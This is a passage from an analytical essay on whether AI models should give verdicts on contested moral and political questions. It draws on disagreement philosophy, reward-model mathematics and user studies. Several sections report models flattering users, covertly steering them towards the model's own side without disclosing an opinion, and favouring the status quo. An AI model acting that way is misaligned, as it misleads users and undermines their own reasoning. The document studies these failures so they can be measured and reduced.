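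As more peers give their opinions, those opinions count for more relative to the original evidence, and an even split among enough peers would justify suspending judgment. Kelly adds, however, that the number of people matters little unless they reached their views independently. His example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation nearly all accepted a certain distinction about language, while most of those who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Both groups had evidently learned their opinions from their teachers, so a hundred such votes are worth much less than a hundred independent ones. The same applies to raters who grew up with the same films, advice columns and religious teaching.

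How far the raters count as the assistant's peers depends on the question. If an assistant has an excellent record in arithmetic, a split among untrained raters gives it little reason to doubt a sum. On moral questions, it is harder to say who is reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), in most real disagreements people have little basis for ranking themselves against the other party, and it is plausible to treat these cases like disagreements between peers.

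Elga is more cautious when a disagreement extends to many related questions. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain dying infants. Because Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these things, she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion. If Ann set aside her views on all of them, she would have no basis for judging Beth's reliability, and the equal weight view would not settle what she should believe. When two people share more of their outlook, Elga thinks each should give the other's opinion significant weight. The cheating question looks more like this second case. People on both sides presumably think that honesty and privacy matter, and differ over which matters more here, so an assistant that was nearly certain of its answer should become less certain.

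A credence of 70%, though, may not need correcting. The assistant learned from human writing that includes advice both for and against telling, and raters' choices helped to train it. Christensen argues that an actual disagreement matters because it makes it more likely that you have made a mistake. If the 70% already allows for the fact that people are divided, the poll adds little new information, and lowering the credence again would count the same evidence twice. Because of that training, the assistant's agreement with the 52 raters is also not independent support for their view.

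Christensen accepts that his view would leave people less confident about much of morality, politics, religion and philosophy. He argues that disagreement is common in these fields because the evidence is thin or people handle it badly, and that it would be odd to be confident in such conditions. But Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, points out that someone who always gives ground to peers must also give ground to peers who reject that policy. He suggests giving ground on many subjects but not on disagreement itself. A developer who wanted the assistant to defer to every split vote would need a similar exception, since informed people would surely split over that rule too.

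In any case, lower confidence isn't a reason for silence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who can't tell whether surgery or medication is better for a patient. She can suspend judgment about which is better, but she still has to choose what to do, and if she investigates for days she has in effect decided against surgery for now. A person who knows about a friend's partner is in the same position, because they will either tell the friend or not. An assistant that is 55% confident in an answer can still say which way it leans, as long as it doesn't sound 95% sure.

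### Forming one's own view

Fisher and colleagues list respect for autonomy among the moral reasons for wanting neutrality. Autonomy could mean that the user makes the decision, or that the user reasons their own way to it. A verdict from the assistant leaves the decision with the user but may well affect their reasoning. Someone who tells a friend something only because an assistant said to will have little to say when the friend asks why, and will be no better prepared for the next hard choice.

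A verdict with reasons, like the sample given earlier, lets the user check those reasons against what they know, whereas a bare "Yes, tell them" gives them nothing to think about. If the friend once said that they would rather not be told, for example, the user can reject the verdict because the reasons for it don't fit. People usually work out what they think by talking to others who have opinions, and it isn't obvious that they would do better with a balanced list.

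Autonomy can also be a reason to answer. A user who asks "What would you do?" has chosen to ask for an opinion. An assistant that withholds one because the user ought to work the matter out alone is being paternalistic, since it overrides that choice for the user's own good. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that users may see attempts at neutrality as censorship and have less control as a result. In their comparison of techniques, refusal and avoidance do badly on user agency.

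Respect for users' autonomy is a reason for an assistant to explain its answer and to avoid pressing a verdict on someone who wants to think aloud. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a verdict from an adult who has asked for one. The case for holding back is stronger when the user seems likely to accept the verdict without considering it, as a child might.

### The same verdict for everyone

The argument from scale is harder to answer, though it depends more on users all getting the same advice than on how many users there are. Suppose a million people ask the cheating question in a year, and 5% of them switch to whichever choice they are advised to make. (These figures are invented too.) If each person asked a randomly chosen rater, 520,000 would hear "tell" and 480,000 would hear "don't". The advice would lead 26,000 people to speak up and 24,000 to keep quiet, a net shift of 2,000.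 If all million heard "tell" from an assistant, the net shift would be 50,000, 25 times as large. The raters would change just as many decisions, but most of their effects would cancel out.

The assistant has improved 50,000 decisions if telling is right and made them worse if it is wrong, with no opposite advice to offset the harm. Fewer people will also have tried the alternative, so there will be less to learn from. If future raters have already asked an assistant the question, their votes will partly repeat its answer, and a new poll will be a weaker measure of what people think independently.

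Some evidence of such one-directional effects comes from politics. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which people of all political leanings talked about politics with several language models. The models had instructions to include their "own subjective thoughts" but not to persuade anyone. Afterwards, participants were more likely to say they would vote for Biden, by up to two percentage points, which is more than Trump's margin in the popular vote later that year. These are old models, and people may not vote the way they say they will. Still, a shift that would hardly matter in one conversation could decide an election if most voters used systems that leaned the same way.

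As an alternative to silence, Fisher and colleagues suggest a range of systems with different biases, which could make the whole market more neutral than any one product, much as a range of newspapers does. But Stray doubts that this is enough, partly because people would choose the system that agrees with them. Designers also can't work out the right stance on every issue in every country. Stray cites research in which models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, depending on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani.

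For personal questions, a simpler remedy is for the assistant to first ask what the user saw, how close the friendship is and whether the friend has ever said they would want to know. Users in different circumstances would then get different verdicts, whereas the calculation assumed that everyone gets the same one. Differences in circumstances are a better reason for verdicts to vary than the random choice of a rater. Asking about circumstances helps much less with abortion or gun control, where the question is what the law should be for everyone.

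### Silence and balance also influence people

Fisher and colleagues argue that no response is neutral. If they are right, holding back also influences people and so does not avoid the problem of scale. They point out that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, that the midpoint between two positions is another position, and that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

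In the cheating case, abstaining may work in favour of the 48, whatever the developer intended. A user who is hesitating over whether to tell the friend, and gets no view from the assistant, may well keep hesitating, and then the friend doesn't find out. One could test this by comparing how many users tell the friend after a refusal, a balanced answer and a verdict.

Withholding a verdict can also be evasive. Russo and colleagues' study shows that models can lean strongly towards one verdict even where people are evenly split. If an assistant with such a leaning says it has no view, the leaning can still affect which reasons it puts first and which it develops most fully. Fisher and colleagues point out that some users may take even a plain fact as an endorsement, for example if the assistant answers the question about the school budget by stating that the current share is 30%. Giving both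 sides equal space can also mislead if it creates false balance. Users can allow for an opinion more easily when the assistant states it openly, although Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models sway even people who know about the bias.

Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system, and one to all the systems that people use.

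| Level | Approximation | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | Declining to answer | Frustrates users and may keep needed information from them |
| Answer | Avoidance | Saying something related without answering | Can confuse users or hint at a position |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Someone must define "reasonable", and answers grow long |
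| Answer | Output transparency | Taking a side and labelling the slant | The slant still influences readers |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and comparable topics alike | Less useful when personal circumstances matter |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's own leaning | Can reinforce the leaning and hide opposing views |
| System | System transparency | Publishing the system's known biases | The biases remain |
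| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Offering many systems with different biases | Users face contradictory answers, and some systems may be unsafe |

Under reflective neutrality, a user who leans towards silence would hear that silence is fine, and one who leans towards telling would hear the opposite, so neither would learn much from asking. Uniform neutrality avoids this but can bring back the problem of giving everyone the same verdict, unless treating users alike means asking them all the same questions first.

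### Fairness as the aim

If every answer has some influence, the developer needs a way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Stray explains why it would be a mistake to train the assistant never to change anyone's mind. A developer could repeat the voting experiment many times and adjust the model until conversations with it left people's voting intentions unchanged. But people sometimes come across good reasons to change their minds, and the training would penalise those changes too. The model would learn to prevent them by arguing back, hiding important facts or even lying. Researchers had described the same problem in robots, where a robot penalised for any change to its surroundings will also try to prevent changes it didn't cause.

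For Stray, a shift in opinion isn't evidence of bias until one knows how it came about. Good arguments may change people's minds legitimately, but an answer that leaves out key facts or picks only convenient examples may not, even if every sentence in it is true. He proposes aiming instead to be fair to the people who disagree, who deserve equal respect even if their views aren't equally good. His test is whether each side would agree that the answer represents it fairly. By this standard, if a balanced account of the cheating question led 60% of users to tell their friend, that result alone would not make it biased.

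John Stuart Mill made a similar demand in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that, and that they need to hear the other side from those who believe it and will defend it as well as they can. Mill wanted people to test their convictions, not to keep quiet about them, although he is sometimes cited in favour of neutrality. A verdict given with the strongest objection to it is closer to what he had in mind than a list of mild considerations. An assistant can't fully meet his standard, because it writes the opposing case itself. The developer can improve that case by checking it against the reasons that the 48 raters gave in their own words.

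Stray does want assistants to avoid verdicts on controversial questions by default, because a widely used system will face a vast number of disputes that its designers never considered, and without further knowledge it is best to treat the people on each side alike. He sees nothing wrong with building moral commitments into AI, and he doesn't think every answer must include every fringe view. The default therefore has less force when the developer has examined a question and found that the reasons on one side fail. It also has less force for private advice, because Stray writes about groups that compete for political power, and someone deciding what to say to a friend is not choosing a policy for the other side to live under. If the user asks what it thinks, an assistant can advise against the view of the 48 and still be fair to them, as long as it gives their reasons in a form they would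 accept.

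## Giving one verdict

Ordinary training can turn a 52 to 48 split among raters into the same advice nearly every time. A developer can therefore end up with an assistant that takes a side on the cheating question without having decided that it should.

### From 52% of votes to 98% of answers

Take the earlier case, in which response A advises telling the friend, response B advises silence, and every rater prefers the response they agree with. Let g be the reward gap r_A − r_B, and σ(g) the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater chooses A. Training on all 100 votes means finding the g that minimises this loss:

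L(g) = −52 ln σ(g) − 48 ln(1 − σ(g))

The slope of this curve is 100σ(g) − 52, so the minimum is where σ(g) = 0.52. There g is about 0.08, the gap given earlier, and the reward model accurately reflects the vote.

If the developer keeps only the majority label, the loss becomes −ln σ(g). It is 0.127 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. Nothing in the label keeps the gap near 0.08, and training pushes it upwards until something else stops it. In practice, two things can limit the gap: developers stop after a few passes through the data, and the reward model also has to fit thousands of other comparisons.

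Next, the developer trains the assistant to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which is the assistant as it was before this step. The best trade-off between reward and penalty gives each response y a probability of

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/τ)

π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving response y, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. With only two responses, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(g/τ). Suppose the reference model was equally likely to give either, and τ is 0.02. Then g/τ is 4, the odds become e^4, or about 55 to 1, and the assistant advises telling the friend about 98% of the time. The table shows how often it does so for other values of τ, and for a reward model that learned from the majority label and stopped at a gap of 2.

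| τ | Gap of 0.08 (all votes) | Gap of 2 (majority label) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 98% | over 99.9% |

The split can therefore be lost even when all the votes are kept. With a weak penalty, the assistant gives whichever response has the higher reward, even when the difference is small. If three raters had voted no instead of yes, the count would be 49 to 51, and with τ at 0.02 the share of answers that advise telling would drop from 98% to 12%. The poll's confidence interval runs from 42% to 62%, so the choice of raters could determine the answer every user gets.

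Real models show a similar hardening. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had language models vote 100 times each in a simulated election between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The base version of Mixtral-8×7B, not yet trained to follow instructions, split 47 to 53. The instruction-tuned version chose Biden all 100 times. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put survey questions to base and tuned versions of three model families. The base versions gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the tuned ones were about as consistent as strongly partisan voters. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the reward step, because tuning also includes training models to imitate written examples.

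With more than two responses, the reward model can reverse the majority's choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each option by how often voters place it above the others. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards reproduce each response's average share of wins, so a response with a higher average share always gets a higher reward.

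Suppose the developer adds response C, a rambling version of B. The 52 raters who prefer A rank the responses A, B, C, and the other 48 rank them B, C, A. A still beats each of the others 52 to 48, so it averages 52%. B loses to A but beats C 100 to 0, so it averages 74%. Adding C, which nobody ranked first, therefore changes the verdict from A to B. The best fit puts B's reward 0.66 above A's and predicts that 66% of raters would choose silence over telling, although 52% chose telling.

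### Reward models on divided pairs

In the two-response example, the reward model at least gave the two responses nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether real reward models do the same, using the two preference datasets in which they had catalogued disagreements. They trained several kinds of reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and checked them on 500 unseen comparisons from each dataset.

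One kind of reward model learned to predict the scores that raters gave on a five-point scale. Trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 labels, it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner, and 0.86 apart when most of them called a tie. The average gap was 1.22 when raters diverged, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and some strongly preferred the other. The gap for these sharpest disagreements was closer to the gap for agreed winners than to the gap for ties.

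Training on every individual vote made the Bradley–Terry models less confident about pairs in general, but no better at identifying divided pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen other pair. Random guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 when Zhang and colleagues treated a small reward gap as the sign of division.

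A small gap can mean either that raters don't care which response they get or that half strongly prefer one and half the other. To separate these cases, Zhang and colleagues trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response, with a mean and a variance. They counted a difference of less than 0.5 between two rewards as a tie and a difference of at least 1.5 as a strong preference.

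Suppose two responses each have a mean reward of 0, and raters' rewards for them vary independently. If each standard deviation is 0.2, about 92% of raters will call a tie. If each is 2, only 14% will, and about 60% will have a strong preference, split evenly between the two responses. A standard reward model would score the responses equally in both cases.

The distributional models reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, about 0.16 better than the standard ones, and were nearly as good or better at predicting which response raters preferred. That is a real improvement, but a detector at 0.65 still gets about a third of such rankings wrong. It could help a developer choose which questions to send to a larger panel, but it can't replace the panel.

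AI judges have the same weakness. When Zhang and colleagues gave a language model a widely used judging prompt, the model named a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that split raters and 73% of the pairs on which raters agreed. A developer who tests with such a judge will see clear wins and losses where people were split.

### What a verdict does to its readers

This matters more if people change their minds when an assistant takes a side. In experiments they often do, at least on hypothetical dilemmas.

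Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) ran an early test in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. ChatGPT had argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how they phrased the question. They recruited 1,851 Americans, showed each one of these answers, and asked for a judgment on a trolley problem. When the dilemma involved pushing someone off a bridge, the advice reversed the majority judgment. The advice had almost the same effect whether participants believed it came from ChatGPT or from a human moral adviser. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgment without it. The analysis covered only the 767 people who correctly recalled both the adviser and the advice, so it may overstate the effect on less attentive readers.

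In two studies with 1,925 participants, Ikeda (2024), *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, likewise found that ChatGPT's advice had much the same effect as expert advice, though some decisions were harder to sway, particularly those based on negative emotions. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants reversed their judgment on one trolley problem after reading a model's counterargument, and 37% on another. No group read the same arguments from a person, so the reversals may be due to the arguments themselves rather than to their coming from a model.

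Two experiments from 2026 suggest that such changes can last. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. One version argued from moral rules and the other from overall consequences. Afterwards, each group leaned more towards its own model's principles, by 0.90 standard deviations on the measure of rule-based judgment and 0.98 on that of consequence-based judgment. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. These are large effects, but the participants had discussed all 20 dilemmas with a model that always argued from the same principles, and then answered the same dilemmas again.

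*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a lighter treatment. Fifty-three young adults rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings. Among the 47 who returned after two weeks, ratings the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings it had tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7, though only 26 people had given any ratings that low.

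The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. But their comparison scenarios already had average ratings near the middle, so the lack of change there is weak evidence against drift.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, found less lasting influence. Robot advice changed people's choices as much as human advice did, but people often moved back towards their first preference after hearing a different view. Someone who consults only one assistant may never hear a second opinion.

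In politics, a model's effect on people's views depends on whether it is arguing a case. Aldahoul and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which voters discussed a policy issue with a language model, and participants moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. Models instructed to argue one side accounted for this whole average shift, moving people over 10 points more than models without such instructions. The researchers detected no effect from the models without those instructions, and their confidence interval excluded the smallest effect they had said in advance would matter.

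That result seems at odds with the earlier experiment by Potter and colleagues, which appears to be the one Stray describes. Most of the 935 registered voters had five exchanges about Biden's and Trump's policies with a model that had not been told to persuade them. Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points, which fits Stray's figure of about two points moving from one candidate to the other. The results may differ because the studies used different models, or because the earlier conversations were about candidates rather than a single issue. The newer study makes it less likely that a model's leaning sways people whenever politics comes up, but it doesn't reduce the risk from openly argued verdicts.

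A verdict on a personal question can also do harm by agreeing with the user. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* in which models were 49% more likely than people to affirm the user's point of view. Participants who got affirming advice about a conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also preferred the flattering models, so a developer who trains on users' preferences may be rewarding flattery.

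Most of these experiments measured judgments about invented cases, and several used a chatbot that kept arguing for its side. A single verdict with reasons, given to someone who knows the friend and the couple, probably has a smaller effect. Even so, the earlier assumption that 5% of users would switch to whatever the assistant advises doesn't seem too high.

### Does the verdict survive a change of wording?

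If an assistant's verdict changes when someone rephrases the question, it can hardly rest on the reasons for either side. Wynes, Shah and Milardović tested one kind of rephrasing in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), they wrote 24 policy dilemmas and varied the size of the trade-off in each from 1% to 100%. They presented every version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, collecting 28,800 responses from six chatbots.

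In one dilemma, wind turbines would pause while birds migrate, reducing the emissions they save by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause but, when told that it was already policy, advised keeping it. Overall, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the models approved existing plans 70% of the time and new ones 34% of the time. Some preference for existing policy is sensible, since change has drawbacks and people have planned around the old rules, but these reasons seem unlikely to justify doubling the approval rate. The researchers found no strong sign of the same bias in advice on recipes or home heating.

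Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that a change as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could also alter models' moral choices. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that favoured inaction more than people do and, unlike people, were biased between "yes" and "no". An assistant that tends to say no might answer "no" both to "Should I tell my friend?" and to "Should I keep quiet?", giving opposite advice to two people in the same position.

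The user's leaning can also change the advice. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six recent models. They first made each model pick a side, then started new conversations in which they posed as users leaning one way or the other and asked for advice. On public policy, three models mostly followed the user's leaning and one, Grok 4.6, tended to push the side it had picked. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer, reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. On moral questions, every model pushed its own side more than four times as hard as on policy. So some developers may need to stop their assistants from echoing users, and others from overriding them.

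A model's role also affects how often it stays neutral. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) gave five models questions on which people disagree and compared three roles: answering the question, judging two opposing answers, and debating, with another copy of the model as judge. Models often chose a neutral option when answering, but declared ties far less often when judging. The neutral share was lower in judging than in answering by 34 to 69 percentage points on moral dilemmas and by 79 to 96 points on controversial public questions. Debate also reduced neutrality on controversial questions, by 35 to 75 points.

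The judges seemed to reward good reasoning and presentation, and choosing an answer for those qualities isn't quite the same as taking its side. The neutral answers are also less impressive than they look, because Radharapu and colleagues had listed neutrality as an option. In an initial test without that option, GPT-4o often picked a side. These are older models, but the experiment shows a risk for any developer who uses AI judges. A model that gives users balanced answers may still supply one-sided labels for training the next model.

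Before letting an assistant give a verdict, a developer can test whether that verdict is stable. For the cheating question, it would ask both "Should I tell?" and "Should I keep quiet?", swap the order in which the options appear, and have the user lean towards telling, towards silence or neither way. That makes 12 versions, and 20 runs of each give 240 answers. If the assistant recommends the same action in nearly all of them, its verdict is stable. If its advice changes with the wording, it has no settled view and shouldn't present one. The developer should also add facts that ought to matter, such as that the friend once said they would want to know, and check that the advice responds to them.

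### When a verdict is still the right answer

A lack of consensus isn't always a sufficient reason for an assistant to stay neutral, as Radharapu and colleagues themselves say. Countries have different laws on alcohol, for example, and developers in each may want a model that takes a definite position.

The most common reason to give a verdict is that the user wants one. Someone who asks "What are the arguments about telling a friend?" has not asked for a decision, but someone who has spent a week going over those arguments and writes "I have to see her tonight, what would you do?" has, and gains little from another list. Balanced answers may lose little approval on questions of public policy, as Stray and colleagues found, but this user has to choose within a few hours.

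Sometimes the assistant itself has to act. An assistant that screens comments for a website must publish or block each one, and one with access to someone's email must send a reply or hold it back. Describing both sides doesn't settle which to do. When the reasons on each side are about equally strong, it is usually better to choose the option that is easier to undo and then tell the person responsible. In the cheating case, this favours waiting a day to confirm what the user saw, because the user can't take the news back. It is a weaker argument for never telling the friend, who may be making plans in the meantime.

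The assistant should also give one verdict when the evidence supports one side, as in the earlier question of whether 0.999… equals 1, even if the raters were evenly split.

In all three situations, the assistant should base its verdict on reasons, not on the four-vote margin. The developer also learns very little by checking the verdict against the vote. A test that scores answers against the majority label would give full marks to an assistant that always says "tell" and zero to one that always says "don't", even though 52% of raters agree with the first and 48% with the second.

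### How to word a verdict

Current models often steer people without saying that they are giving an opinion. Pradhan and colleagues had two AI models classify the replies in their experiment. On questions posed as hypotheticals, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly when the user leaned against the side the model had picked, compared with 16% when the two agreed. Only 15% of all one-sidedly critical replies presented a view as the model's own. The share was 42% for Claude Sonnet 5 and zero for Muse Glimmer. No human raters checked these classifications, so the exact figures are less certain than the large differences between models.

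An assistant could steer a user who leans towards silence by asking "Have you thought about how betrayed your friend will feel when they find out you knew?" and adding two more points in favour of telling the friend. The user would know what answer to give even though the assistant never said "tell them", and would find this harder to argue with than an openly stated verdict.

Better disclosure looks technically feasible, because the information it would need seems to be present in the model even when the reply doesn't show it. Pradhan and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect whether the model's pick matched the user's side. For Ministral, which followed the user's political leaning almost perfectly, the probe was right 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%. When they altered the activity along the corresponding direction,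 the advice reversed in two of the three models they could examine.

The experiment by Krügel and colleagues suggests that disclosure won't remove the influence, but users will know that they are reading a judgment and can ask what it is based on.

For the cheating question, a well-worded verdict might read:

"I'd tell your friend, as long as you saw it yourself. They're making decisions about their life without knowing something important. I'm not very confident about this. When 100 raters considered this question, 52 said to tell and 48 said not to. The best reason not to tell is that you could be wrong about what's going on between them, and you can't take it back. If your friend has ever said they'd rather not know, I'd change my answer."

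The first sentence gives the answer and the condition it depends on. The rest gives the user ways to disagree, including a fact about the friend that perhaps only the user knows. The answer reports the vote as a count of 100 raters because "most people would tell" would pressure the user to follow the majority when the vote was nearly tied. "The right thing to do is" would hide that anyone disagrees.

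A developer can check this wording by asking the original raters, both the 52 and the 48, which side the answer takes, how sure it sounds, and whether it states the other side's best reason fairly. If the 48 say their reason is missing or the answer makes it sound foolish, the developer can rewrite that part without changing the verdict.

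## Presenting several views

A user who asks "What do people think about telling a friend?" wants to know what views people hold and why. An answer that presents several views should explain both without taking a side. It is easy to write a bad answer, such as "some would tell and some wouldn't," which fits any divided question and doesn't help the user.

### Choosing the positions

People who vote the same way can hold different views, so the vote is a poor guide to their positions. Consider a hypothetical breakdown of the 100 raters in the cheating poll. Of the 52 who voted yes, 40 would simply tell the friend, while 12 would go to the partner first and tell the friend only if the partner refused to. Of the 48 who voted no, 30 think it is the couple's business, and 18 would keep quiet until they were surer of what they had seen. The 12 and the 18 voted on opposite sides, but they would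 take much the same next step, which is to find out more.

An answer that includes every variation soon becomes too long to read, as Stray and colleagues point out. They suggest a cut-off from the theory of fair representation. If there are n people and the answer has room for k positions, any group of at least n/k people with similar views should have its view represented. With 100 raters and room for four positions, the threshold is 25. The groups of 40 and 30 each qualify. The groups of 12 and 18 are each too small, but if the developer considers their views close enough, they form a single group of 30 who would look into it first, and the answer needs three positions instead of two.

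This rule depends on how many raters hold a position, not on how good their reasons are. It would exclude a sound position that only five raters thought of and include a popular one that the evidence refutes. A developer should therefore first check whether the question is open, as described earlier, and can then add a rare position if it gives the user an option they may have missed. The next section discusses how to measure the share of raters' views that an answer covers.

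### Writing each position

For their political study, Stray and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write each side's case separately, in about 150 words, and then merge the two into one answer of at most 150 words. The merged answer had four paragraphs: an opening that addressed the question, a shortened case for each side, and a closing on the trade-offs. The two cases had to be the same length. On each issue, the case in favour came first for half the questions.

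Drafting each position separately is worth copying, because a model that writes both at once may frame the dispute in the terms of the side it leans towards and reduce the other side to a list of objections. Alternating which position comes first is also useful, but it balances the order only across many conversations, since each user still reads one position first.

As with a verdict, the developer should check the wording with the raters whose views it describes. One standard is the "ideological Turing test", which a description passes if readers can't tell that the writer doesn't hold the view. Raters will probably object if the description gives a weak reason in place of their best one, or uses verbs that favor one side, such as "points out" for one view and "claims" for the other.

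The assistant should also separate disputed facts from disputed values. A survey could show that "Telling usually ends the friendship" is false, but "A friend is owed the truth" is a value judgment that a survey can't settle. If the answer presents both as things that some people believe, the user can't tell which one to look up. It is better to state each factual claim once, separately from the positions, with whatever evidence there is, and to admit it when there is none. The separation is never perfect, since people also disagree about which sources to trust, but naming the source lets the user judge it.

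Here is a poor several-views answer to "Should you tell a friend that their partner is cheating?":

"Some people believe honesty is essential in a friendship, while others feel it may be best not to get involved. This is a deeply personal question, and only you can decide what is right for you."

Nothing in it is false or unfair, but it contains one reason, for one side, and the user surely knew that reason already. Most of the words are there to sound balanced. A better version might read:

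"People disagree about this, mostly over what you owe a friend and how sure you need to be.

"Some people would tell your friend, who may be planning a future without knowing the truth about the relationship and would be hurt to learn that you knew."

"Some would stay out of it, because the couple should sort it out themselves and may have an arrangement you don't know about.

"Some would find out more first, perhaps by talking to the partner. You may have misread what you saw, and the partner may decide to own up.

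"What did you see, and has your friend ever said whether they'd want to know? Hardly anyone on any side would pass on a rumour as fact."

The assistant describes each position in 27 words, including reasons that its holders gave. In the last paragraph, it states the one point on which nearly everyone agrees and asks for the two facts most likely to help the user decide. It doesn't end with "it's up to you" because the user already knows that.

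### Maximum equal approval

A developer who has several candidate answers still needs a way to pick one. Stray and colleagues propose *maximum equal approval*. People on each side of the question rate every candidate, and the developer calculates each side's average approval, s₁ and s₂. Then there are two steps. Discard any answer if another one does better with one side and at least as well with the other. From the answers that remain, called the Pareto frontier, choose the one with the smallest gap:

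y* = the answer y on the frontier that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Suppose the raters in the cheating poll score six answers from 0 to 1, with these results:

| Answer | Raters who would tell | Raters who wouldn't | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: tell | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Verdict: keep quiet | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Bare refusal | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.00 | No |
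| Poor several-views answer | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | No |
| Better several-views answer | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Several views, with a stronger case for silence | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.10 | Yes |

Both sides dislike the refusal equally, so it has no gap, and a developer who looked only for equal treatment would choose it. But the better several-views answer scores higher with both groups than the refusal or the poor answer, so the frontier excludes those two. Of the four answers that remain, the better several-views answer has the smallest gap and wins.

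With few candidates, the rule can still produce an odd result. For example, the frontier might contain only two answers, one scoring 0.90 and 0.65 with the two sides and the other scoring 0.60 and 0.70. The rule would pick the second because its scores are only 0.10 apart, even though the side less satisfied with that answer would be happier with the first. Stray and colleagues also tried choosing the answer with the highest minimum score, but this made little difference to their results. In a small test, it makes sense to report results from both rules.

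Small panels also give noisy results. If individual scores typically lie about 0.3 from their side's average, the gap between the average scores of 52 raters and 48 has a margin of error of about 0.12, three times the winning gap in the table. The panel could easily show that the better answer beats the refusal, but not that the answer's balance is exactly right.

The two sides count equally regardless of size. If the poll had split 90 to 10, the average of the 10 would count as much as the average of the 90. Stray and colleagues regard this as a protection for minorities. It does protect them on questions of values, but on questions of fact it can give a small group that is wrong an equal say over the answer.

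### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tested the idea in the study mentioned earlier, on 20 policy issues that divide Americans. For each issue, they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to angry on either side. They generated eight responses to each question, 1,600 in all. Five of the eight were ordinary answers, one each from Llama Maverick, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5.4 also wrote one response for each side and one balanced response, using the four-paragraph format.

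The 7,434 participants each gave their own position on four issues, read one response on each, and rated it without knowing which model had written it. The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings. Answers on whether they approved were scored from 0 ("strongly disagree") through 0.5 ("neither") to 1 ("strongly agree"). A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average rating was a little below "agree", not that 68% of people approved.

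| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it was the equal-approval choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Conservative case (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
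| Liberal case (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

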